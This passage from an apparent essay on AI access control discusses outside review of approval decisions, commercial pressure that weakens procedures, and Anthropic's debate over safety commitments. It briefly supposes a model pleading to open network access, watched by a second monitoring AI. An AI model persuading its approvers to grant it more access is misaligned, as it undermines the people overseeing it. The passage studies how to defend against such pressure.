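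Outside reviewers may also be more willing to examine people's decisions. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's own report on the incident lacked self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture, and found METR's report very different.

For the company in the example, a useful review would start with requests the reviewer picks at random, including refused ones, plus every case in which executives overruled a refusal. The reviewer would see the original records and interview approvers without their managers present. A small business can't expect METR to do this review, but it could ask an outside auditor to do it once a year.

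### Pressure that doesn't come from the model

Suppose that in the flood example the model only reports that two years of data are missing. The project lead has promised a customer results by Monday, and a manager asks the approvers whether they could open the network just this once. The manager's request could lead to the same unsafe access as a plea from the model, even though the model has persuaded nobody and a second AI watching its conversation would have nothing to flag.

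Commercial pressure can also weaken the procedure between requests, without any persuasion by the model. A manager with a sensible business reason, such as saving three hours of staff time a day, may move internet access into a category that needs only one approver, or cancel the rehearsals during a busy quarter.

AI companies face a much larger version of this pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a public exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, and that a newer, weaker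 framework contained nothing binding on internal deployment.

Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility, and that it could raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. He listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations compelled several of those choices. Both companies also told Mills they were willing to accept delays. Anthropic said it had held up the early training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

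These examples are evidence that companies don't always yield to commercial pressure. But letting the argument for staying at the frontier influence a decision about access is dangerous, because the argument applies equally well to every request. Refusing any of them might slow the company down, so an approver who accepted the argument once would have trouble rejecting it later.

The best protection is probably to plan for the delay a refusal would cause before anyone has a deadline. The company could include a spare day in every week-long task for decisions about access, and tell customers about it. If executives still overrule a refusal for commercial reasons, they should have to write down how much money was at stake, so that the outside reviewer can see why the company was willing to take the risk.

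This pressure may soon affect more decisions inside AI companies. Mills reports a debate about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If models were kept internal, the companies' staff would decide how much access the strongest ones get, while their employers depended on those models for research and products.
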